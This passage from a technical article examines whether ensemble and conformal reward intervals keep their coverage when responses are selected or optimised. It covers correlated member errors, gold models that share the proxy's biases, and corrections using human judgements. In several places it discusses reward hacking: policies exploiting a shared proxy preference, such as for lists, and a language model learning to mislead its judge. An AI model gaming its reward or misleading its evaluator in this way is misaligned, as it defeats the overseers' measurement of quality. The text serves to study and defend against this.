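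This was because the first agent rarely visited the outer room, so there was little data about it. Single networks assigned high rewards there by accident, and averaging five networks lowered those rewards. The spread between members could also reveal an error, but only when they make different mistakes. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all preferred lists, so averaging couldn't remove that preference. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and rewards were simple, and that what helped there may not help at larger scale.

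### What the covariance of errors determines

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a paper from August 2026, describes the difference between these cases mathematically. Suppose the errors of $K$ members each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac1K + \frac{K-1}{K}\rho\right).$$

When the members share an offset on each prompt, the expected variance among them is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. As the correlation $\rho$ rises, their spread shrinks while the error of their mean grows. The table shows this for five members with $\sigma = 1$ and normal errors, using the mean ± 3.04 sample standard deviations as the interval.

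| Correlation | Typical error of the mean | Typical spread among members | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 63% |

An ensemble can be in the middle row on held-out pairs and in the last row on the responses that optimisation produces.

The members' scores alone can't reveal the correlation. If every member overrates lists by 1 point, their scores are the same as they would be if lists were really 1 point better and the members had no such error. The paper proves in general that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

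Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average verdict of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The trained model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The evaluators weren't fully independent, because one of them was the model being trained.

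The August paper also limits the damage that a finite search can do. Suppose the ensemble mean's errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Leaving out offsets, the expected overestimate of the best of $N$ responses is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log N}.$$

For 16 responses and $v = 1$, the limit is 2.35, compared with the exact value of 1.77 in the opening example. The limit grows slowly, reaching 3.33 for 256 responses. The expected loss in gold reward from not choosing the best response is at most twice the limit.

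The guarantee still holds when the search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors on the next response, given the search's results so far, still average zero and satisfy the same limit on their tails. Training a language model can easily break this condition. If all members overrate lists by 1 point, and the share of lists rises from 8% to 50%, the average error rises by 0.42 even though the members disagree no more than before. According to the paper, the guarantee doesn't cover training that breaks this condition.

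Applying the guarantee also requires a value for $v$, which the members' disagreement can't provide. The paper tried to bound it using 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical estimate of 0.017. A useful bound would have required roughly 100,000 pairs.

### Conformal intervals during training

Conformal intervals don't depend on disagreement among members, but Pan and colleagues guarantee coverage only if new responses are exchangeable with the calibration responses. Training a language model changes the responses it writes, so this condition may not hold. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) therefore reweight the calibration data at each training step to match the current responses. They summarise each response by features of an AI judge's assessment, and assume that responses with the same assessment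 have the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. A language model that learns to mislead the judge would break this assumption.

*C-GRPO* (2026) instead shows that coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions. After calibration on grade-school mathematics with a target of 88%, coverage stayed well above the guaranteed minimum even on much harder science questions. But that minimum can be very low. Best-of-16 selection alone produces a distance of 0.78, so 95% coverage before selection would guarantee only 17% for the selected response.

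### Better choices with poor coverage

Ensembles can still help against exploitation. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test, when a single reward model chose the summary, a larger reward model scored it above one from the starting language model 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds. Coste and colleagues also found gains, as measured by a gold reward model. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, moving from one judge to five raised the share of correct selections on mathematics problems by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overestimation.

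Coverage can be poor despite these gains. Averaging five ensemble members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.77. In the opening example, this lowers the winner's average overestimate from 1.77 to 1.37. But with or without the ensemble, if the developer sets the width of the intervals correctly for single responses, the winner's coverage is 67%.

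Choosing from more responses can improve the choice even as coverage falls. When gold rewards vary as much as independent errors do, going from 16 to 64 responses raises the selected response's expected gold reward from 1.25 to 1.66 standard deviations above average, but coverage drops from 81% to 65%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for experiments in general, between bias in the estimate for the chosen option and regret, the value lost by not choosing the best one. In the opening example, regret is zero because all 16 responses are equally good.

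Uncertainty penalties can also reduce the risk of a bad result. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three responses in which the estimate for the worst one was very noisy. Accounting for the variance cut the chance of doing worse than choosing uniformly at random from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulated errors were independent and averaged zero, and the method was given their variances. A shared preference for lists would violate the first two assumptions and could make the estimated variances far too small.

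### A coverage test under optimisation

The gold-model test can be extended to selected and unfamiliar responses, with gold scores as the truth at every stage.

1. Train the ensemble on sampled labels as before, and choose one fixed reference response for each test prompt.
2. Generate a pool of, say, 256 responses per prompt from the starting language model. Compute an interval for each response's difference from the reference and check it against the gold difference.
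3. Calculate the coverage of the highest estimate for $N$ = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Repeat this for the highest lower bound if developers will select on that.
4. Train the language model against the ensemble and save checkpoints along the way. At each one, generate new responses to the same test prompts, which the training must not use, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Repeat everything with fresh labels and seeds, including the training of the language model.

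Step 3 doesn't require new samples for each $N$. In a pool of $M$ responses ranked from lowest to highest estimate, the response at rank $k$ is the best of a random subset of size $N$ with probability

$$\binom{k-1}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}.$$

Weighting the hits by these probabilities gives the average over all possible subsets. At $N = 256$, only one response per prompt counts, so measuring coverage precisely requires many prompts.

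At each checkpoint, the result for $N = 1$ measures the effect of shift without further selection. The tester should report how many misses are overestimates, the average error, and the interval width. If errors grow while widths stay the same, the ensemble's spread doesn't reflect the change in the responses.

An extra ensemble member can help identify the cause of low coverage. The tester trains six members, computes intervals from five, and runs the test twice, once with the gold model as the truth and once with the sixth member. Errors specific to the five, including the winner's curse they cause, lower coverage in both runs, while errors common to all six lower it only against the gold model. If coverage at some checkpoint were 90% against the sixth member and 50% against the gold model, most of the shortfall would come from errors that disagreement within the ensemble could not reveal.

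## Whether a gold model shares the proxy's errors

Coverage can be measured against a sixth ensemble member and against the gold model. Comparing the two results exposes errors that all six members share, but only if the gold model doesn't share them. If the members and the gold model all overrate lists, for example, the intervals can contain the gold difference and still miss the difference that describes human preferences.

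For one pair of responses, write $\hat\Delta$ for the proxy's estimate, $\Delta_G$ for the gold difference and $\Delta_H$ for the difference that describes human preferences. Then

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta_H = (\hat\Delta - \Delta_G) + (\Delta_G - \Delta_H).$$

A coverage test measures $\hat\Delta - \Delta_G$, the proxy's error against the gold model, but not $\Delta_G - \Delta_H$, the gap between the gold model and humans. Whether this gap matters depends on how the gold and proxy models are related. The gold model may have labelled the proxy's training data, come from the same model family, or been trained on the same human comparisons. One experiment can combine these relationships, but each affects the test differently.

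### The gold model labels the training data

In the basic gold-model protocol, gold labels are the proxy's only source of information about rewards. If the gold model underrates answers that admit uncertainty, its labels will favour confident answers, and the proxy will learn to favour them too. The test is still valid because the gold reward is the true reward by definition, even if it is odd.

The gap becomes a problem when someone reads the same intervals as claims about people. Suppose the proxy's error against the gold model is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the 95% interval is exact, at $\hat\Delta \pm 1.96\sigma$. If the gap is independent of that error, with mean zero and standard deviation $k\sigma$, the interval contains the human difference with probability

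$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Coverage of the gold difference | Coverage of the human difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 95% | 92% |
| $\sigma$ | 95% | 83% |
| $2\sigma$ | 95% | 62% |
| $4\sigma$ | 95% | 37% |

Using four times as many gold labels typically halves $\sigma$, so coverage of the human difference falls from 83% to 62%, while coverage measured against the gold model stays at 95%.

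The gap may also be concentrated in one kind of answer. If it is zero on 90% of pairs and about $3.2\sigma$ in size on the rest, coverage of the human difference is 87% overall but 11% on the affected pairs.

The independence assumption can fail in either direction. A small proxy may not learn the gold model's quirks, so its errors relative to the gold model partly cancel the gold model's own errors. If the two errors are equally large, coverage of the human difference returns to 95% at a correlation of −0.5 and drops to 74% at +0.5.

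None of this applies directly to a developer who trains a proxy on human labels, because that proxy never learns from the gold model. The developer needs to know whether the interval method would work as well with human labels as it did with gold labels.

### The gold model and the proxy are relatives

A proxy may learn the reward from a gold model in its own family more easily than it would learn human preferences. Both models start from similar internal features, so the proxy may already have most of the features it needs to reproduce the gold reward. The control experiment that gives the proxy the gold model's own features is the extreme case of this overlap.

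Suppose a method's intervals account correctly for errors from label noise, which have a standard deviation of 1, but not for anything the proxy's features can't represent. If missing features add errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 against a related gold model and 1.5 against human preferences, coverage is 94% in the test but 72% in use. The test correctly measures coverage of the gold model's rewards, but these are easier to cover than human preferences.

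In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that model families have persistent preferences. They used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while models built on Google's Gemma did the same for words about relationships. When the same developer trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

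The same difference appeared in the language models before any reward training. It also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. Choosing a bigger gold model from the same family may not help, since the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with the size of the language models. But single-word answers are very different from ordinary responses, so we can't convert these results into reward errors on a typical pair.

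In an experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out story pairs. A proxy from the same model family, with an eighth as many parameters, agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of the same pairs. We would expect this difference if a related gold model were easier to learn than people's preferences. But votes are also noisier than a fixed model's labels, which could explain the difference even if the shared family had no effect.

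Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences could matter more on unfamiliar text, where fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their original models. If so, coverage on unfamiliar responses would be especially overstated when both models come from one family. They propose measuring the gold model's agreement with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. Rising agreement would support the hypothesis, although it wouldn't show that human preferences had moved away from both models.

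The model that writes the test responses can also be related to the gold model or the proxy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes judges that inflate a language model's scores because its training text came from a model related to the judge. In a coverage test, this bias would add a gap between gold and proxy scores that depends on which model wrote each response.

### The gold model learns from the same people

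A gold model can also be trained on the same human comparisons as the proxy and used only for evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their ensembles with a larger T5 model that they had fine-tuned on the same data. They warned that its errors "might be correlated" with those of the smaller models, so they also used PaLM 2 as a judge, a model from another family that had not been trained on the reward data.

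Here the gold model's score isn't the truth behind the proxy's labels. Both models are estimating the human difference, and both make errors. Let $e_P = \hat\Delta - \Delta_H$ and $e_G = \Delta_G - \Delta_H$. The test measures $e_P - e_G$, so any error the two models have in common cancels. If both errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation is $\rho$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_P - e_G) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

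At a correlation of 0.9, the proxy's error appears to be only $0.45\sigma$. Suppose its intervals are half as wide as they should be, at $\pm 0.98\sigma$. They contain the human difference 67% of the time but the gold difference 97% of the time. A tester would conclude that the intervals were slightly too wide.

| Correlation of errors | Apparent coverage of exact intervals (true coverage 95%) | Apparent coverage of half-width intervals (true coverage 67%) |
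|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

When the errors are independent, the gold model's mistakes add to the proxy's measured error and make good intervals look bad. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, this effect cancels the opposite effect of shared errors, but a tester can't know the correlation without another measure of human preferences.

A more accurate gold model reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If its error is half as large as the proxy's and the correlation between the two errors is still 0.9, the half-width intervals appear to have 90% coverage. The test overstates coverage whenever that correlation exceeds half the ratio of the gold model's error to the proxy's.

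Training the proxy and gold models on separate human data prevents them from learning the same mislabelled comparisons, but they can still share errors that come from pretraining or from habits common to all the annotators. Eisenstein and colleagues raise the pretraining problem with an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who used one reward model for reinforcement learning and another, trained on separate comparisons, to measure the results. Both reward models were built on language models with the same pretraining data, so the experiment may have understated how far the optimised reward had drifted from the true one.

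### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for known biases in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of current benchmarks. They found some biases that the models share and others that point in opposite directions in different models.

All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. If one of these models were used as the gold reward to check another's intervals, both would score honest expressions of doubt too low, and the test would miss some of the error.

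To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues wrote a short and a long correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words, and paired each with a wrong answer. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one, perhaps because their developers had selected training data to remove the earlier preference for length. A gold model with the older model's preference would make a newer proxy's length errors look larger than they are.

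The models also scored text higher or lower for resembling the style of particular language models, and their scores were sensitive to the order of answers and to agreement with the user. So using a different reward model as gold may remove one shared bias and leave another. The correlation between the proxy's errors and the gold model's can also vary by type of response, so an average would not describe it well.

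### Agreement with people is a weak measure of the gap

Researchers usually justify a gold model by how often it agrees with human choices. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the larger T5 model agreed 79.5% of the time on summaries and 71.5% on assistant answers. These figures reflect both the gold model's errors and noise in the human labels, so 79.5% could be close to the best possible result or well below it.

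Agreement also doesn't measure the size of the differences. A gold model that doubled every human difference would agree with people as often as a perfect one, but it would give a pair with a human difference of 2 a difference of 4, which is a gap of 2.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, treat a judge's quality as another unknown. They study a judge that scores each answer on a fixed scale, and ask whether the scores reveal the true ranking of the language models that wrote the answers.

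When answers are scored only as correct or wrong, a weak judge can be enough to rank language models by accuracy. Suppose the judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A language model with accuracy $\pi$ then gets a pass rate of $0.3 + 0.5\pi$, which rises with $\pi$. The ranking is right even if these two rates are unknown, provided they are the same for every language model and the judge passes a higher share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

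With three possible scores, even unlimited data from the judge may not show which model is better. Suppose the judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 30%, 40% and 30% of model X's answers, and to 40%, 15% and 45% of model Y's. If the judge is accurate, the averages are 2.00 for X and 2.05 for Y, so Y is better. But the judge would give the same scores if it wrongly gave a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 and the true averages were 2.13 for X and 2.10 for Y, which would make X better.

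Vossler and colleagues therefore put a prior on the judge's error rates and on how much those rates vary between the language models it scores. This widens the intervals for ranks. They compared the result with a bootstrap, which resamples the questions but treats the judge's scores as correct.

| Benchmark | Coverage of true ranks, bootstrap | Coverage with uncertain judge quality |
|---|---|---|
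| GPQA (science) | 55.6% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.4% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 36.8% | 73.7% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 100% | 100% |

The nominal level was 95%. On GPQA, the estimated rankings were about equally accurate with both methods, so the gain there came from reporting more uncertainty. The results are imprecise because each ranking contains at most 19 language models, and the researchers deliberately chose weak judges. The ground truth for Omni-MATH also came from a language-model judge, though this one could see a reference solution, so even that coverage figure may be affected by errors the judges share.

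The same reasoning suggests reporting coverage over a range of plausible gold-human gaps instead of assuming the gap is zero. Evaluators would need a basis for choosing that range, though, and a prior that is too narrow would again produce false confidence.

### When a failed test still counts

Defenders of gold tests can accept all these limits and still argue that the tests are useful for finding bad methods. If a method's 95% intervals contain the gold model's reward only 60% of the time, the method has failed, whether or not the gold model resembles people. Passing the test shows only that the method works for that one reward function, but a single failure is enough to rule out that it works for all of them.

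This argument holds when the training labels are sampled from the gold model and the experiment meets the method's stated assumptions. One counterexample refutes a claim that a method covers any reward function, but many methods come with weaker guarantees. A linear head's interval assumes that rewards are linear in its features, so a failure may only show that this gold reward is not linear in them. A 95% Bayesian interval should have 95% coverage on average over its prior, but coverage can be lower for one fixed gold reward that is an unusual draw from that prior.

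Whether the failure would recur with human labels depends on its cause. If the ensemble's spread leaves out label noise because all the members learn from the same labels, the failure will recur, since human labels are noisy too. If the gold model has an odd formatting preference that a small proxy can't learn, the failure may not recur, because people may not share that preference. The control in which the proxy receives the gold model's features helps distinguish these explanations.

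The defence is much weaker when the gold model only scores the results. Exact intervals appear to have 83% coverage if the two models' errors are independent and equally large, so a result of 83% doesn't show that the intervals are inexact. But if the gold model's error is no larger than the proxy's, the apparent error can't exceed $2\sigma$, even with perfectly opposite errors. With normal errors, exact intervals would then show at least 67% coverage, so a clearly lower result means they aren't exact. If the gold model's error is at most half the proxy's, the minimum rises to 81%. Using either minimum requires evidence about the size of the gold model's error.

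### Other families and several gold models

The most direct way to check whether model family matters is to train proxies from two families on labels from gold models of both families. The coverage figures below are invented to show the comparison.

| | Gold model from family 1 | Gold model from family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy from family 1 | 94% | 85% |
| Proxy from family 2 | 86% | 93% |

Coverage averages 93.5% within families and 85.5% across them. Each gold model and each proxy appears in both averages, so the 8-point difference can't come simply from one gold model being easier to learn or one proxy being better. The cross-family results are the more cautious guide to coverage on human preferences, although those preferences could be harder to learn than either gold reward.

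Models from different families may still share many errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven families carried only about as much information as two independent judges. By the usual formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

When gold models only score the results, two of them can correct for each other's independent noise. Let their errors be $e_1$ and $e_2$, and suppose all errors average zero. Multiplying the proxy's apparent errors against the two gold models and averaging over pairs gives

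$$E[(e_P-e_1)(e_P-e_2)] = \operatorname{Var}(e_P) - \operatorname{Cov}(e_P,e_1) - \operatorname{Cov}(e_P,e_2) + \operatorname{Cov}(e_1,e_2).$$

If the three errors are independent, only $\operatorname{Var}(e_P)$ remains, which is the variance of the proxy's error against the unobserved human reward. A tester can compare this variance with the intervals' width. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* applies this idea to ensembles. In its simulations, the corrected variance stayed within 0.002 of the true value, 0.625, however noisy the gold scores were.

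Shared errors make the correction misleading. If all three errors have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 instead of the correct 1. A single gold model would have given 0.2, because its independent noise partly offsets the underestimate caused by shared errors.

The paper also compared two learned gold models from different families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If two rankings of the same responses have a correlation of −0.21, at least one of them must have a correlation of 0.63 or less with any human ranking of those responses. Averaging coverage over two such gold models would hide this disagreement, so the tester should report coverage for each separately.

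### A bias added on purpose

A tester can create a gap of known size by adding a bias to the gold reward before drawing the labels, then measuring coverage against the original reward. Suppose the biased reward gives lists an extra point, the proxy learns this preference fully, and its other errors in the difference between two responses' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. When only one response is a list, 95% intervals that are exact for the biased reward contain the original difference only 48% of the time. If 30% of pairs are like this, overall coverage is 81%.

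The intervals don't widen in response to the bias, but the experiment shows how much damage a bias of a given size would do and whether a method meant to detect or remove such biases works.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar experiment that measured accuracy instead of coverage. The researchers contaminated the training data so that a sycophantic phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of a preferred response. They then tested reward models on ordinary pairs and on pairs whose rejected response contained the phrase. On ordinary pairs, the standard Bradley-Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, especially after heavy contamination.

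A tester can also remove some biases from a gold model. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations separately for long and short correct answers and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for length. They then subtracted the component along that direction from each new response's activations. Scoring the same responses with and without this step would give a tester two gold rewards that differ mainly in their treatment of length. The method worked for length, expressions of doubt and answer order, but not for sycophancy or sensitivity to a model's style. Adding or removing biases helps only with those that someone has already thought of.

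### Answers that can be checked

For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program can check whether an answer is correct without relying on another reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used five benchmarks whose answers can be checked this way. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt and left out prompts on which almost all the answers were right or almost all were wrong. The best reward model they tested preferred the correct answer 69% of the time on average, but only 59% on difficult science questions. Newer models may do better.

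Correctness labels can set an upper limit on coverage, even though they don't give the size of the reward difference, if we accept Frick and colleagues' assumption that expert humans would always prefer the correct answer. The true difference, the correct answer's reward minus the incorrect one's, is then positive, so an interval entirely below zero must miss it. If this happens on 12% of the labelled pairs, coverage on the labelled pairs is at most 88%, and a claim of 95% coverage on them is false.

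The ceiling can't show that coverage is good, because an interval from 4 to 6 passes even if the true difference is 1. The assumption is also doubtful for ordinary users, who may prefer a clear explanation with a small mistake to a correct answer they can't follow. The check can't be used on the many prompts that have no single correct answer.

### A small human sample

Human judgements are the only direct evidence about the gap. With one human label per pair, a tester can estimate its systematic part by fitting

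$$P(\text{a person chooses A}) = \sigma\bigl(c\,\Delta_G + \gamma^\top z\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $c$ corrects the scale of the gold differences, and $z$ records how the responses differ in length, format or other features. If $c$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is zero, the sample gives no sign of a gap related to those features. With 2,000 labels and a feature that differs by one unit on half the pairs, the standard error of its coefficient is about 0.07, enough to detect a bias of 0.3. This approach misses any part of the gap that doesn't depend on the chosen features.

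The tester needs several judgements per pair to correct individual differences. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem of many precise but biased estimates, each with a noisy estimate of its bias. Subtracting the estimated bias restores coverage but adds that estimate's noise to the result. The paper's alternative uses all the cases to estimate how large the biases usually are, and subtracts only part of each estimated bias.

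Suppose the errors are normal and independent, the proxy's error and the gold-human gap each have a standard deviation of 1, and human judgements estimate each gap with a standard error of 2. The options are then as follows.

| Treatment of the gap | Half-width of the interval | Coverage of the human difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.96 | 83% |
| Subtract the full estimate | 4.38 | 95% |
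| Widen every interval for the typical gap | 2.77 | 95% |
| Subtract one fifth of the estimate and widen for the rest | 2.63 | 95% |

The last row uses Ling and colleagues' method, and the fraction of one fifth is the variance of the gaps, 1, divided by the total variance of the estimates, 1 + 4. The method improves only slightly on simple widening here because the human estimates are so noisy. For both methods, the 95% is an average over pairs, so coverage will be lower for pairs with unusually large gaps.

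The number of judgements required depends on the scale. If the proxy's error is 0.3 in reward units, the same proportions require a standard error of 0.6 for the human estimate. For a pair on which people split 70 to 30, this takes roughly 13 judgements, or 2,600 for 200 such pairs. Collecting that many is feasible, and measuring each human difference precisely would take far more.

Estimating averages over many pairs takes less human data. Sargent and colleagues remove an AI judge's average bias by combining its predictions with human choices. In a simplified version, people choose A on 60% of a small sample, while the judge predicts 70% for that sample and 68% for a much larger set of prompts. The judge's prediction for the sample is 10 points too high. Subtracting this excess, which is also present in its prediction for the larger set, gives a corrected estimate of 58% for that set. The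 full method gives the judge less weight when its predictions are less informative.

Sargent and colleagues prove that, unless the judge is perfect, this kind of estimate keeps its usual precision only if humans continue to judge some randomly selected comparisons. Their method corrects scores for whole chatbots, so it can't close the gap on a particular pair.

All these corrections depend on human judgements of the right responses. Ling and colleagues assume that biases in different cases come from one distribution, unrelated to how precise each estimate is. The gap may be small on a sample of ordinary responses but much larger on the responses that best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning favours. The tester therefore has to collect human judgements at those stages too, including on the responses that are selected.
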